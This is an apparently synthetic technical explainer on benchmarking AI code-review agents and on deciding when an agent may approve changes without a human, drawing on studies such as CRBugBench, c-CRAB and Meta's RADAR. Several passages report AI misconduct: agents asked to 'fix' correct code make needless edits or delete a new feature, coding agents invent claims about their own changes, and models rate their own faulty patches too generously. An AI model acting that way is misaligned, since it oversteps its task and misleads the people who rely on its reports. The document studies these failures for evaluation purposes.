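For Sol, the new prompt was better than any group of agents and cost less than the original setup. But it made the agent report about 1.5 more findings per review, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of the extra findings were wrong. A pipeline that checks findings before posting them can handle the extra ones more easily than a developer can.

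With Opus 5, the prompt added about four findings per review but did not improve recall within the top five. The researchers think newer models have already learned the behaviour such prompts encourage. A setup that suits one model can also become expensive with the next. When they ran Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, it used nine helper agents per review, compared with 0.1 for Opus 4.8, and the cost rose sharply.

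More thinking time can greatly improve a cheaper model's recall. Luna's rose from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, but the highest setting cost 23 times as much.

### What human reviewers add in this test

Yang and colleagues report that humans caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. The human figure is 50% because the researchers chose 500 bugs that people had caught and 500 that they had missed, not because they ran an experiment in which people and agents reviewed the same changes. The combined figure counts all of the first 500 bugs plus the 64.2% of the second 500 that the agent caught.

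The paper's justification for the even split is that its pipeline produced similar numbers of both kinds of bug, 49.7% and 50.3%. But those numbers also depend on the pipeline's filters and on which bugs people reported. If human reviewers caught 80% of a project's known bugs before the merge, the agent would catch 76.5% at the same detection rates, and the two together would catch 92.8%.

People may also review less carefully after reading the agent's comments, which the combined figure doesn't account for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* found that human reviewers given an automated review looked mainly at the code it flagged. The agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with the agent could expect to miss some of the bugs they catch.

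In the researchers' model, humans were better than agents at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Some of this difference may come from how bugs enter the benchmark. Users report crashes after release, but few report code that is hard to maintain, so the list of bugs that humans missed contains more crashes.

### Turning human comments into tests

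c-CRAB, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, scores reviewers by running tests rather than by asking a model whether two comments mean the same thing. For each human comment, a model writes a test that fails on the original change and passes once someone has addressed the comment. The reviewer under test reviews the change, and a separate coding agent edits the code using only that review. If the test now passes, the reviewer gets credit.

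The researchers started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. They removed comments that nobody could check objectively, comments for which they couldn't produce a valid test, and comments describing issues that the coding agent couldn't fix even when given the comment. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests. Human reviewers score 100% by construction, because every remaining comment had already led to a passing test.

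| Reviewer | Comments | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | | 41.5% |

Codex made about 7 comments for every test that passed, and Claude Code made about 18. The other comments can still be useful. The researchers checked 92 comments from six of the pull requests by hand and found that 84% pointed out a valid problem or suggested an improvement. The sample is small and that definition of usefulness is generous, but the result shows that a low score against human comments is weak evidence about precision.

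The tests are also not fully objective, because 192 of the 234 inspect the code's text or structure and can reject a good solution that looks different from the expected one. Only the other 42 run the code to check its behaviour. In one case, a person objected that a database field's 200-character limit was too short and asked for a field with no limit. Claude Code reported the same problem but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation, and it failed the test. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, because the suggested fix doesn't solve the underlying problem. But Claude Code's comment would still have been useful to a team that mainly wants to know about the problem.

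Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 38.1% of the behavioural tests and differed only on the structural ones. With only 42 behavioural tests, that tie could easily be chance. The results are also probably out of date, since the coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and newer models have made large gains on CRBugBench.

### GitHub's ReviewBench

In October 2026, GitHub released *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark of 219 representative pull requests from open-source projects. Its ground truth comes from several sources. Unlike CRBugBench, it has a public leaderboard that reports precision as well as recall.

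Foma (2026), an AI agent with its own blog, queried the leaderboard on October 11. Copilot's Balanced setting ranked first of 28 entries, with 87.8% precision and 26% recall. It was usually right when it commented, but missed about three of every four confirmed issues. Opus 5's 71.9% on CRBugBench isn't directly comparable, because that test requires finding one bug per change, whereas ReviewBench counts many kinds of issue.

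Recall on serious problems is much higher. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Even if each of the 219 changes had one critical bug, the difference would be only about 11 bugs.

GitHub's result is more favourable to mixed groups than that of Yang and colleagues, who found that three different models together beat Opus 4.8 alone by only about 1.5 points. GitHub compared setups at the same budget, which is fairer for a team with a fixed amount to spend. The two tests also used different models, so a team considering a group of models should run its own comparison.

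GitHub used ReviewBench and live experiments to design Copilot's three settings, for which Pogorelec gives these results:

| Setting | Design | Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers that vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | Three reviewers and a checker | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight reviewers across three models and a checker | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

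The 61% recall for Balanced is more than double its October figure, but GitHub probably used a different set of issues for this estimate, so its update to the setting may not explain the whole increase. The comparison between settings is also rough, because GitHub tried Max on 30,000 internal reviews and the other two on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside projects.

If the estimates are right and an average change has two real issues, Max finds 0.2 more issues per review than Lite for an extra $7.71. That is about $39 per additional issue, which is cheap for a payments bug but expensive for a nit.

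### When the benchmark's author sells a reviewer

GitHub's own product led GitHub's leaderboard. CRBugBench found that Copilot's command-line tool did better than Claude Code, and most of its researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Whoever designs a test chooses the code changes, the settings and what counts as a match, and each choice can favour a product they know well. These ties don't make the results wrong.

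The effect can be large. According to DeepSource, the review vendor Greptile reported that its own product had a recall of 82% on 50 bugs, well ahead of the next tool. When its competitor Augment Code ran a test on the same five repositories, Greptile scored 45%. With 50 bugs, chance could move a score by more than ten points, but it is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. DeepSource also sells a reviewer, so it has an interest in discrediting its rivals' tests.

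Several benchmarks that look independent also share material. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* explains that the tests by Greptile, Augment Code and Martian, an AI company, draw on the same 50 pull requests. Leading all three is therefore weaker evidence than leading three tests that use different pull requests. Martian's *CodeReviewBench* (2026) also discloses that its ground truth builds partly on data from companies whose reviewers it evaluates.

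### Building a test from your own repository

A private test avoids many of these problems. Its bugs are less likely to be in a model's training data, and it reflects the team's own code and standards. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, took this approach. Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, describes how the company started with comments by trusted reviewers, turned them into concrete issues and packaged each as a repeatable task. (The name is the same as GitHub's, but the benchmark is different.)

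A team could build one as follows:

1. Collect bugs that people confirmed and fixed, both from review comments and from reports after the merge. Expect to discard most candidates. If a team's review discussions resemble those in CRBugBench, it will need to read about 500 to get 50 bugs.
2. Find the change that introduced each bug. Start with `git blame`, then have someone who knows the code check the result. Look by hand for bugs whose fix is in a different file from the cause, because the automatic method tends to lose them.
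3. Restore the repository to the version that the reviewer would have seen. For a bug caught in review, use the commit that the person commented on, since the final version already contains the fix. Remove later commits and the original discussion, and block access to the hosting site.
4. Describe each bug by what triggers it and what goes wrong. "Checkout crashes on an expired code" is a better target than "`discount_rate` has a problem", which a vague comment could match.
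5. Run the reviewer with the same instructions, tools and posting limits that it has in daily use. Count the known bugs among the comments it would actually post, and report bugs caught before and after the merge separately.
6. Use one or more models to match findings to bugs, and check at least 40 of their decisions by hand.
7. Have a person judge a random sample of the findings that match nothing. This gives an estimate of precision. Add any newly confirmed bugs to the list, then rescore every reviewer against the new list.

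If the evaluation relies on a coding agent to make fixes, as c-CRAB does, the team should also run that agent with an empty review. If a test still passes, the agent can find that problem without the reviewer's help.

A test with 50 bugs can identify a very poor reviewer but is too small to choose between two good ones. At a recall of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 bugs and 6 with 200. Running both reviewers on the same bugs helps, because the team can then compare only the bugs that one found and the other missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 bugs that the other misses, and misses 5 that the other finds. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the team should collect more bugs before paying extra for the one that found more.

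The team should set aside some of the bugs while it adjusts the reviewer's instructions, then use them to check whether improvements carry over to unfamiliar code. It should also rerun the test whenever the model changes and add recent bugs over time.

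## Testing whether the reviewer approves bad changes

A reviewer can describe a bug correctly and still approve the change that contains it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 55 faulty changes at three effort settings, for a total of 495 reviews. The models approved the change in 290 reviews, and in 111 of those their written feedback named the defect. On a test that measured only bug finding, the models would score 52%, but they both named the defect and refused the change in only 29% of reviews.

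A reviewer can also fail by rejecting good changes, as the models that Jin and Chen tested often did. A test made only of bad changes, like those in CRBugBench, would give a perfect score to a reviewer that blocks everything.

A test of verdicts therefore needs both good and bad changes, and it should let the reviewer pass a case to a human. Research has concentrated on comments rather than verdicts. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 papers and found a growing emphasis on generated output such as review comments.

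### Collecting bad changes and good ones

The best bad changes to test with are ones the team merged and later reverted, or ones that caused an incident after merging. They passed the tests and a review, so they resemble the ones a live reviewer has to catch. Somebody should read each change before adding it, because teams also revert sound changes, for example when a launch slips. If there are too few, the team can add early versions of pull requests that a human reviewer sent back because of a real defect.

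A pull request that closed without a merge is not necessarily bad. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's earlier contact with the project raised the chance of acceptance more than the presence of tests did. A merge is also weak evidence that a change is good. The same paper cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. Passing the tests doesn't prove a change is good either. In *SecProbe* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 security fixes that passed the tests and judged 8 incomplete.

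A change should therefore count as good only after it has been in use for some time without trouble. The shop's discount change looked fine for three weeks, so a two-week wait would have put it in the wrong group. Waiting several months is safer, and someone should still check a sample by hand.

The team should match each bad change with one or two good ones of similar size and age from the same part of the program. Otherwise a reviewer could score well just by rejecting large changes. Two versions of the same pull request match even more closely. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) contains 3,687 pairs of an earlier version and the version that the project finally accepted. The team still needs to check the later version. At the shop, the second version fixed the checkout crash but still contained the bug with reissued codes.

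As in a test of bug finding, the team has to restore the repository to its state at the time and hide later commits, reverts and discussion. This doesn't remove what a model remembers from training. Given only the text of an issue, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes that Shen and colleagues used, not counting lines already quoted in the issue. This memory didn't seem to help it judge other people's fixes. At medium effort, it approved 64% of the faulty changes for issues whose official fix it could reproduce completely, and 27% of the faulty changes for other issues. The issues it remembered completely may have been harder to review. Testing on recent private changes avoids the memory problem.

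### Recording the verdicts

The reviewer should run with its everyday settings, and each run should end in one of three outcomes. Here are invented results for the shop, with 60 bad changes and 120 good ones:

| Type of change | Bad: approved | Bad: blocked | Bad: passed to a human | Good: approved | Good: blocked | Good: passed to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display text | 1 of 15 | 9 | 5 | 38 of 40 | 1 | 1 |
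| Discounts and stock | 5 of 30 | 15 | 10 | 42 of 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Payments | 6 of 15 | 3 | 6 | 16 of 30 | 2 | 12 |
| All | 12 of 60 | 27 | 21 | 96 of 120 | 6 | 18 |

The false approval rate is 20%. The false block rate is also 20%, counting good changes sent to a human as blocked. The reviewer approved 7% of the bad text changes and 40% of the bad payment changes, so the shop might let it approve text changes but not payment changes.

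The reviewer passed 39 of the 180 test changes (22%) to a human. The share would be lower in daily use, because a third of the test changes are bad and far fewer real ones are. If 5% of real changes are bad and the mix of types is the same, the reviewer would pass about 16% to a human. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting unresolved cases and cost alongside the results for correct and incorrect changes, since improving one figure can make the others worse.

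Crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers should be counted separately. In live use these cases should go to a human, but they are not evidence that the reviewer recognised its own uncertainty.

The test should run the reviewer several times on each change. A reviewer that approves 20% of bad changes may approve the same fifth on every run, or it may approve each bad change one time in five. The difference matters because many reviewers run again after every push. In the second case, a bad change reviewed three times has a 49% chance of being approved at least once. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews by Opus 5.5 at high effort, no verdict changed, but with so few repeats, the true share of verdicts that change could still be as high as 16%.

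A team can also use disagreement between runs to decide which changes a person should review. *SecProbe* had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each of 353 security fixes twice, in separate calls, from 0 to 100. The ratings differed by more than 20 points for 41 fixes. An expert reviewed those and judged 29 incomplete. This method misses any bad change that gets two high ratings. Luna also had a reference fix to compare with, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

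### The same reviewer on easier and harder changes

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 50 are bad. A reviewer that approves 20% of the bad changes and 80% of the good ones makes 770 approvals: 10 bad changes and 760 good ones. Its defect rate among approvals is 10/770, or 1.3%. The table repeats the calculation for the same reviewer with other shares of bad changes:

| Bad changes submitted | Bad changes approved | Good changes approved | All approvals | Defect rate among approvals |
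|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 40 | 640 | 680 | 5.9% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 10 | 760 | 770 | 1.3% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 2 | 792 | 794 | 0.25% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. Its defect rate falls from 1.3% in the middle row to 0.25% in the last only because developers submitted fewer bad changes. A program that approved everything would have a defect rate of 1% in the last row, which looks better than the real reviewer's 1.3% in the middle row.

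A low defect rate among approvals is therefore weak evidence of a good reviewer, particularly if the team started with its safest changes. When the team starts using the same reviewer on riskier code, the defect rate can rise several times. To predict the new rate, the team needs the reviewer's false approval and false block rates for that type of change and an estimate of the share of those changes that are bad.

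Shen and colleagues report that 16.7% of the AI-written changes that pass the ordinary tests for Django, a tool for building websites, fail stricter ones. By the same arithmetic, using the rates they measured, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would lower the share of approved changes that are faulty from 16.7% to 9.1%, which still leaves about one in eleven.

### How many bad changes are enough

A perfect score on a small test can be luck. Suppose a reviewer approves none of 60 bad changes. A reviewer that wrongly approves 5% of bad changes in the long run would still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of that result. By the usual 95% confidence standard, the upper bound on the false approval rate is therefore about 4.9%. When a reviewer approves no bad changes, dividing 3 by the number tested gives a quick approximation of this bound.

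| Bad changes in the test | False approvals | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 28% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The first row is the shop's result for display text. The reviewer approved only one of 15 bad changes, but 15 is too few to show that it is safe even for text.

Running each of the 60 changes five times produces 300 verdicts, but it doesn't lower the bound to 1%. The extra runs show how consistent the reviewer is on those changes, but provide little evidence about other kinds of mistake. A small team may never collect 300 bad changes of one type. The team can still use a smaller test to reject a poor reviewer, then limit what a promising one may approve while gathering more evidence.

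### What published tests have found

Shen and colleagues tested the reviewer on 90 changes to Django that coding agents had written to resolve real issues. All 90 passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but 55 were faulty, mostly because they failed a stricter set. The reviewer could read the issue, search the repository and run code, but it had no internet access. It was instructed to refuse a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

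| Model | Effort | Faulty changes approved | Correct changes refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| | High | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.02 |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.03 |
| | High | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

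More effort reduced false approvals in every model. Opus improved mostly between low and medium effort, while Sonnet improved more between medium and high. At low effort, Opus gave 18 verdicts without any recorded reasoning, all of them approvals. Twelve of those changes were correct, so some of its apparent skill at recognising good code may have come from approving by default.

Even at high effort, Opus typically took less than a minute per review, a small fraction of the time the best reviewer on CRBugBench needed. A reviewer that spends more time building and running the program might reject more of the faulty changes.

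The labels are the bigger uncertainty. After seeing the results, the researchers rechecked every change against written rules and relabelled 11 of the 90. Seven changes first labelled faulty had failed only because the stricter test required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the wording of a message. A model then classified whether the issue required the behaviour behind each remaining failure. It classified the behaviour as required for only 6 of the 55 faulty changes and as not required for 32. Opus at medium effort approved one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. Its false approval rate for clear failures may therefore be much lower than 47%, but six changes are too few to establish this.

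Some of the false blocks are also debatable. Across all the models and settings, the reviewers refused a correct change 27 times. In 18 of these cases, they had found a real defect that was also in the project's official fix. A team should decide before the test whether a change that leaves an old bug in place counts as good.

*MathlibPR* offers a different kind of verdict test. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics in which a computer checks every proof, so a change that compiles is already logically correct. Human reviewers still decide whether it fits the library's conventions and is worth adding. Xie and colleagues asked agents whether a version of a change was ready to merge, not ready or uncertain. "Not ready" meant that the author later revised that version or that the project never accepted it. These are the outcomes for 500 ready and 500 unready changes, worked out from the published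 rates:

| Agent | Ready: approved | Ready: refused | Ready: no decision | Unready: approved | Unready: refused | Unready: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 92% | 5% | 3% | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 38% | 5% | 57% | 23% | 12% | 65% |

Claude Code and Codex each refused only 12% of the unready changes, but Claude Code approved 23% of them and Codex approved 83%. Comparing only these false approvals makes Claude Code look far better. It approved fewer because 44% of its runs produced no valid answer, mainly due to malformed output and timeouts, and another 17% ended in "uncertain". Codex almost never answered "uncertain", even though it was usually wrong about unready changes.

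These models are now old, and they could read the repository but not change it. Many of the unready changes presumably had problems with naming or documentation rather than bugs. The result is still a warning for teams that want an agent to enforce their conventions, because it may approve nearly any change that works.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reviewer can stay silent about good code. Its benchmark has 450 buggy cases and 50 clean ones in each of five programming languages. To create the buggy cases, a model writes its own version of a real change, and the differences between that version and the merged code are turned into a checklist of points that a good review should cover. For a clean case, the only correct response is "No comment".

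The benchmark combines both parts into one score, with 90% of the weight on the buggy cases and 10% on the clean ones. The best standard model, GPT-4.1, scored 34.2 out of 100, and a version of GPT-4o trained for the task scored 41.1. You can't tell from the combined score how a reviewer treats clean code. GPT-4.1 could have reached its score by covering 38% of the checklist points and commenting on every clean case, or by covering 27% and staying silent on all of them. The benchmark also tests only part of what a verdict requires, because staying silent on a change isn't the same as approving it.

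Agents that can edit code may be especially prone to changing code that is already correct. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three models to review and fix five correct pull requests, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% and removed the new feature in the other 20%. When a separate checking program first reported that there was nothing to fix, all three models left the code alone every time. The request to "fix" probably encouraged the edits, and five pull requests are a small sample. A team whose agent both reviews and repairs code should still include correct pull requests in its test and count every edit to them as a failure.

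### When the same model writes and reviews the code

AI products often review their own work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the change also reviewed it. The model that wrote the change and the model that reviewed it may have differed, because one product can run several.

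*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share training data and therefore blind spots, so one is a poor check on another. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often both make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each approve 20% of bad changes, both will approve 4% of them if their mistakes are independent, and 20% if their mistakes are always the same.

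In Shen and colleagues' results, Opus at medium effort approved 47% of the faulty changes and Haiku at high effort approved 51%. If their mistakes were independent, the share approved by both would be roughly 24%, but it was 38%. This overlap may not be due to the models being from the same family, since some changes are hard for any reviewer and some of the labels are doubtful. Whatever the cause, a team can't predict how often two reviewers will both approve a bad change by multiplying their false approval rates. It has to run both on the same bad changes and count how many both approve.

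There is clearer evidence that a model should not review code in the conversation where it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real issues and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers measured how often a correct patch would get a higher rating than a faulty one if someone picked one of each at random:

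| Where the model rated its own patch | Correct patch rated higher |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 99% |
| In its next message in the same conversation | 92% |
| In the same message as the patch | 89% |

The ratings got worse mainly because models were too generous to their own faulty patches. Telling a model that it had written a patch didn't cause the problem, and the problem disappeared when the patch came from another model. A test that uses stored patches can therefore miss it. If the live agent writes and reviews code in the same conversation, the test has to let it write the code before reviewing it.

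Even the 89% looks much better than Shen and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that the faulty patches here failed the ordinary tests, while all of Shen and colleagues' had passed them. Testing a reviewer on bad changes that ordinary tests would catch overstates how good it is at reviewing.

Starting a new conversation with the same model removes the shared context, but the model may still miss the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.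 The experiment measured how many errors the reviewers found, not whether they would have approved the work, but it gives no reason to choose a weak reviewer just because it is a different model.

A model might also favour its own code because it recognises the style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's solution only about 64% of the time. After the researchers removed differences in surface style, no model significantly preferred its own code. However, in a study of model judges in general, not just of code, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that replacing a few words reduced the judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference returned when more of the stylistic differences were removed. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent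 in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no self-preference when a program could check the result. The first two studies asked models to choose between two answers, whereas a reviewer judges one change at a time, so self-preference is probably a smaller concern than shared blind spots.

### When the description is wrong

A pull request's description can lead a reviewer to assume the code does what the author says, as happened with the Selenium task in CRBugBench. In a survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% of human reviewers also said they relied on the author's reasoning when checking complex human-written changes. For AI-written changes, only 15.0% said they trusted the code if its tests passed.

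A pull request description can be wrong without anyone meaning to mislead. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that coding agents can invent statements about their own changes, as language models do elsewhere. Descriptions can also be incomplete. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites research in which about 44% of commit messages omitted either what had changed or why.

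The shop's developer might have written, "Expired codes now show a message. Nothing else changes." The developer believed nothing else would change, but the checkout page crashed. A careful reviewer would test the second sentence by searching for other pages that call `discount_rate`, while a trusting one would approve after reading the cart page and seeing the message.

A team can test whether descriptions influence the reviewer's approvals by rerunning the changes without them. If the reviewer approves a bad change only when it can read the description, the description probably influenced the decision. The team should also rerun good changes, because without a description the reviewer may reject good code when it can't tell what the code is for. In *MathlibPR*, adding the title and description made little difference. Codex recognised 9.4% of unready changes without them and 12.0% with them.

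Another option is to give the reviewer the original request without the author's summary. Shen and colleagues did this by supplying the issue but withholding the coding agent's messages. The reviewer then knows what the change should do and must check the code to see whether it does. An author may also deceive a reviewer deliberately, and a test built from honest mistakes doesn't measure that risk.

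## Choosing which changes an agent may approve alone

A team can let an agent approve a change alone when a human review of it would cost more than it saves. That is the case when

```
P(bad) × h × C_escape < C_review
```

P(bad) is the probability that a change the agent has approved is bad, and h is the share of those bad changes that a human reviewer would catch. C_escape is the cost of a defect that gets through, and C_review is the cost of the review. Suppose a person would catch half of the bad changes, an escaped defect creates 40 hours of work and a review takes half an hour. The agent may then approve a change alone if the probability that it is bad is below 0.5 / (0.5 × 40), or 2.5%.

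P(bad) times h is the share of changes in which a reviewer would catch a defect. The break-even share is 1.25%, so a half-hour review is worthwhile if it stops at least one defect in every 80 changes. A team can count these catches directly instead of estimating P(bad) and h separately.

The online shop from the earlier sections can apply the rule to its verdict test. The table uses invented costs and the assumption that 5% of the changes developers submit are bad.

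| Type of change | Defect rate among approvals | Cost of an escaped defect | Limit | Skip human review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display text | 0.4% | 4 hours | 25% | Yes |
| Discounts and stock | 1.0% | 40 hours | 2.5% | Yes |
| Payments | 3.8% | 400 hours | 0.25% | No |

The shop tested only a small number of text changes, but mistakes in display text do so little harm that the small sample hardly matters. The test put the upper bound on the share of bad text changes the agent would approve at 28%, and even at that rate, only about 1.5% of its approvals would be defective. The decision on discounts is less secure, because if 10% of discount changes were bad, the defect rate among approvals would be 2.2%, just under the limit.

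Each input is easy to get wrong. The value of h depends on how carefully people review, and some reviews may be cursory. Vercel, a web hosting company, found in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that people had approved over half of the pull requests in one large repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. If a five-minute glance catches only 2% of bad changes, the limit rises to about 10%. A team in that position could improve its reviews instead of dropping them.

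Reviews also make authors wait. Vercel's pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge after they were ready for review. If the wait adds another half hour of work for the author, the limit in the first example doubles to 5%.

Rare disasters lower the limit. If one escaped defect in a hundred causes an outage that wastes 4,000 hours, the average loss per escaped defect doubles from 40 hours to 80, and the limit halves to 1.25%. A team can reduce this loss by making changes easy to undo. The Claude Code team, for example, releases changes gradually and behind switches that it can turn off quickly. But turning off a switch can't undo a leak of customer data, so a human should still review changes that could cause one.

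### How Meta's RADAR selects changes

RADAR, Meta's system for merging low-risk diffs without a human reviewer, treats diffs differently according to who or what wrote them. Many come from an AI agent that follows a runbook, a prewritten prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues describe the gates for these diffs:

1. The runbook needs a clean record. Over the past 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services), had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged enough diffs for those rates to mean something. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
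2. The diff must not touch open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) or code that requires additional reviews.
3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the diff is to cause an incident. A limit of P20 admits only the safest 20% of diffs, and P50 admits the safest half. Runbooks on an approved list get P50, and other AI sources get P20.
4. A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every change in a safe category, such as formatting, logging or removing unused code. A suspected bug, a security or performance risk, or a major structural change disqualifies the diff.
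5. The diff must pass deterministic validation, meaning ordinary automated checks that don't rely on a model's judgement.
6. RADAR waits for a set time before merging, during which a person can still reject the diff.

Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 diffs up to 2,000 for runbooks with an established safety record. The limit reduces the damage if a runbook starts producing faulty code, though 2,000 bad diffs in a day would still be a serious problem.

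By default, diffs written by people qualify only if they are among the safest 5% (P5). Their authors need a suitable role and a team that is on call to deal with failures, and engineering interns need 60 days at the company. If a diff passes, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to drop the later review too. The rules are much looser for programs that make fixed edits without a language model, such as reorganising a file's imports. Meta vets such a program once, then skips the risk score and the AI review for its diffs.

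RADAR's second gate would have sent the shop's discount change to a person, because the payments team has to approve changes in that folder. Simple exclusions like this one prevent automatic approval even if both models misjudge the diff, and a small team can copy them without training a risk model.

The risk limits are harder to copy because a percentile ranks diffs against one another, while the decision rule depends on the probability that a diff is bad. The safest half of the changes to a text page may be safer than the safest twentieth of the changes to a payment system. If a team's work becomes riskier overall and the team recalculates its percentiles, a P50 limit will still admit half of the diffs. A team should therefore measure the defect rate at each limit before choosing one.

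Groups within Meta can also set their own limits. One group sets such a loose risk limit for automated diffs that it has practically no effect, and relies on the language model instead. The overall results therefore mix several versions of RADAR, some much stricter than others.

### What Meta's revert rate can prove

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs, at a peak of 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Its diffs are reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and cause production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. They were selected because they were low-risk, so they would have had fewer reverts whoever reviewed them. The ratios therefore don't show that automatic approval is safer than human review.

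Suppose a company has 10,000 changes: 6,000 simple and 4,000 complex. Authors later revert 1% of the simple changes and 5% of the complex ones, regardless of who approved them. The agent reviews 5,000 of the simple changes, and people review the rest.

| Approved by | Type of change | Changes | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Simple | 5,000 | 50 |
| People | Simple | 1,000 | 10 |
| People | Complex | 4,000 | 200 |

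The agent's revert rate is 1% and the human reviewers' is 4.2%, even though the agent's review adds nothing. Suppose the agent is worse than the human reviewers, so that 70 of its 5,000 changes need reverting instead of 50. Its revert rate is then 1.4%, one third of theirs. Meta's ratio for reverts could therefore come from an AI reviewer that lets through 40% more faulty changes than a person would.

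Selection could also explain much of the ratio for incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the others at 0.44 times, a 13-fold difference without any review. RADAR selects more strictly, and it also excludes any runbook with a recent incident.

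The figures are still good evidence that RADAR as a whole picks out safe diffs, which is what Meta needs it to do. They don't show how much the language model contributes. Another team also can't use them in the decision rule, because Adams and colleagues give ratios instead of the underlying rates.

The ratios may also make RADAR look slightly safer than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate them over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. People may have merged some of those, but the rest could not be reverted. Even if all the reverts came from diffs that RADAR merged, the revert rate for those diffs would be just over half that of other diffs.

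Meta also relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they report a single revert ratio for all the diffs rather than one for each limit. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident, and none was "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts thought human review would not have prevented any of the incidents, in which case h in the decision rule was close to zero for the most serious failures.

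Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% cut would already bring the time to zero. If they mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. They also report a 35% cut in the median time diffs spend in review. That is possible, but simple diffs would probably get through human review faster too.

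Meta could separate the effect of review from that of selection by sending a random share of eligible diffs to human reviewers and comparing the outcomes. No company discussed here has published such an experiment.

### What other teams allow

In *AI is approving our pull requests*, Intercom, which makes customer service software, describes how it lets an agent approve some of its code changes. The team behind PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, published a plan in May for its own version of RADAR (PyTorch, 2026). That version, GreenLight, now approves pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

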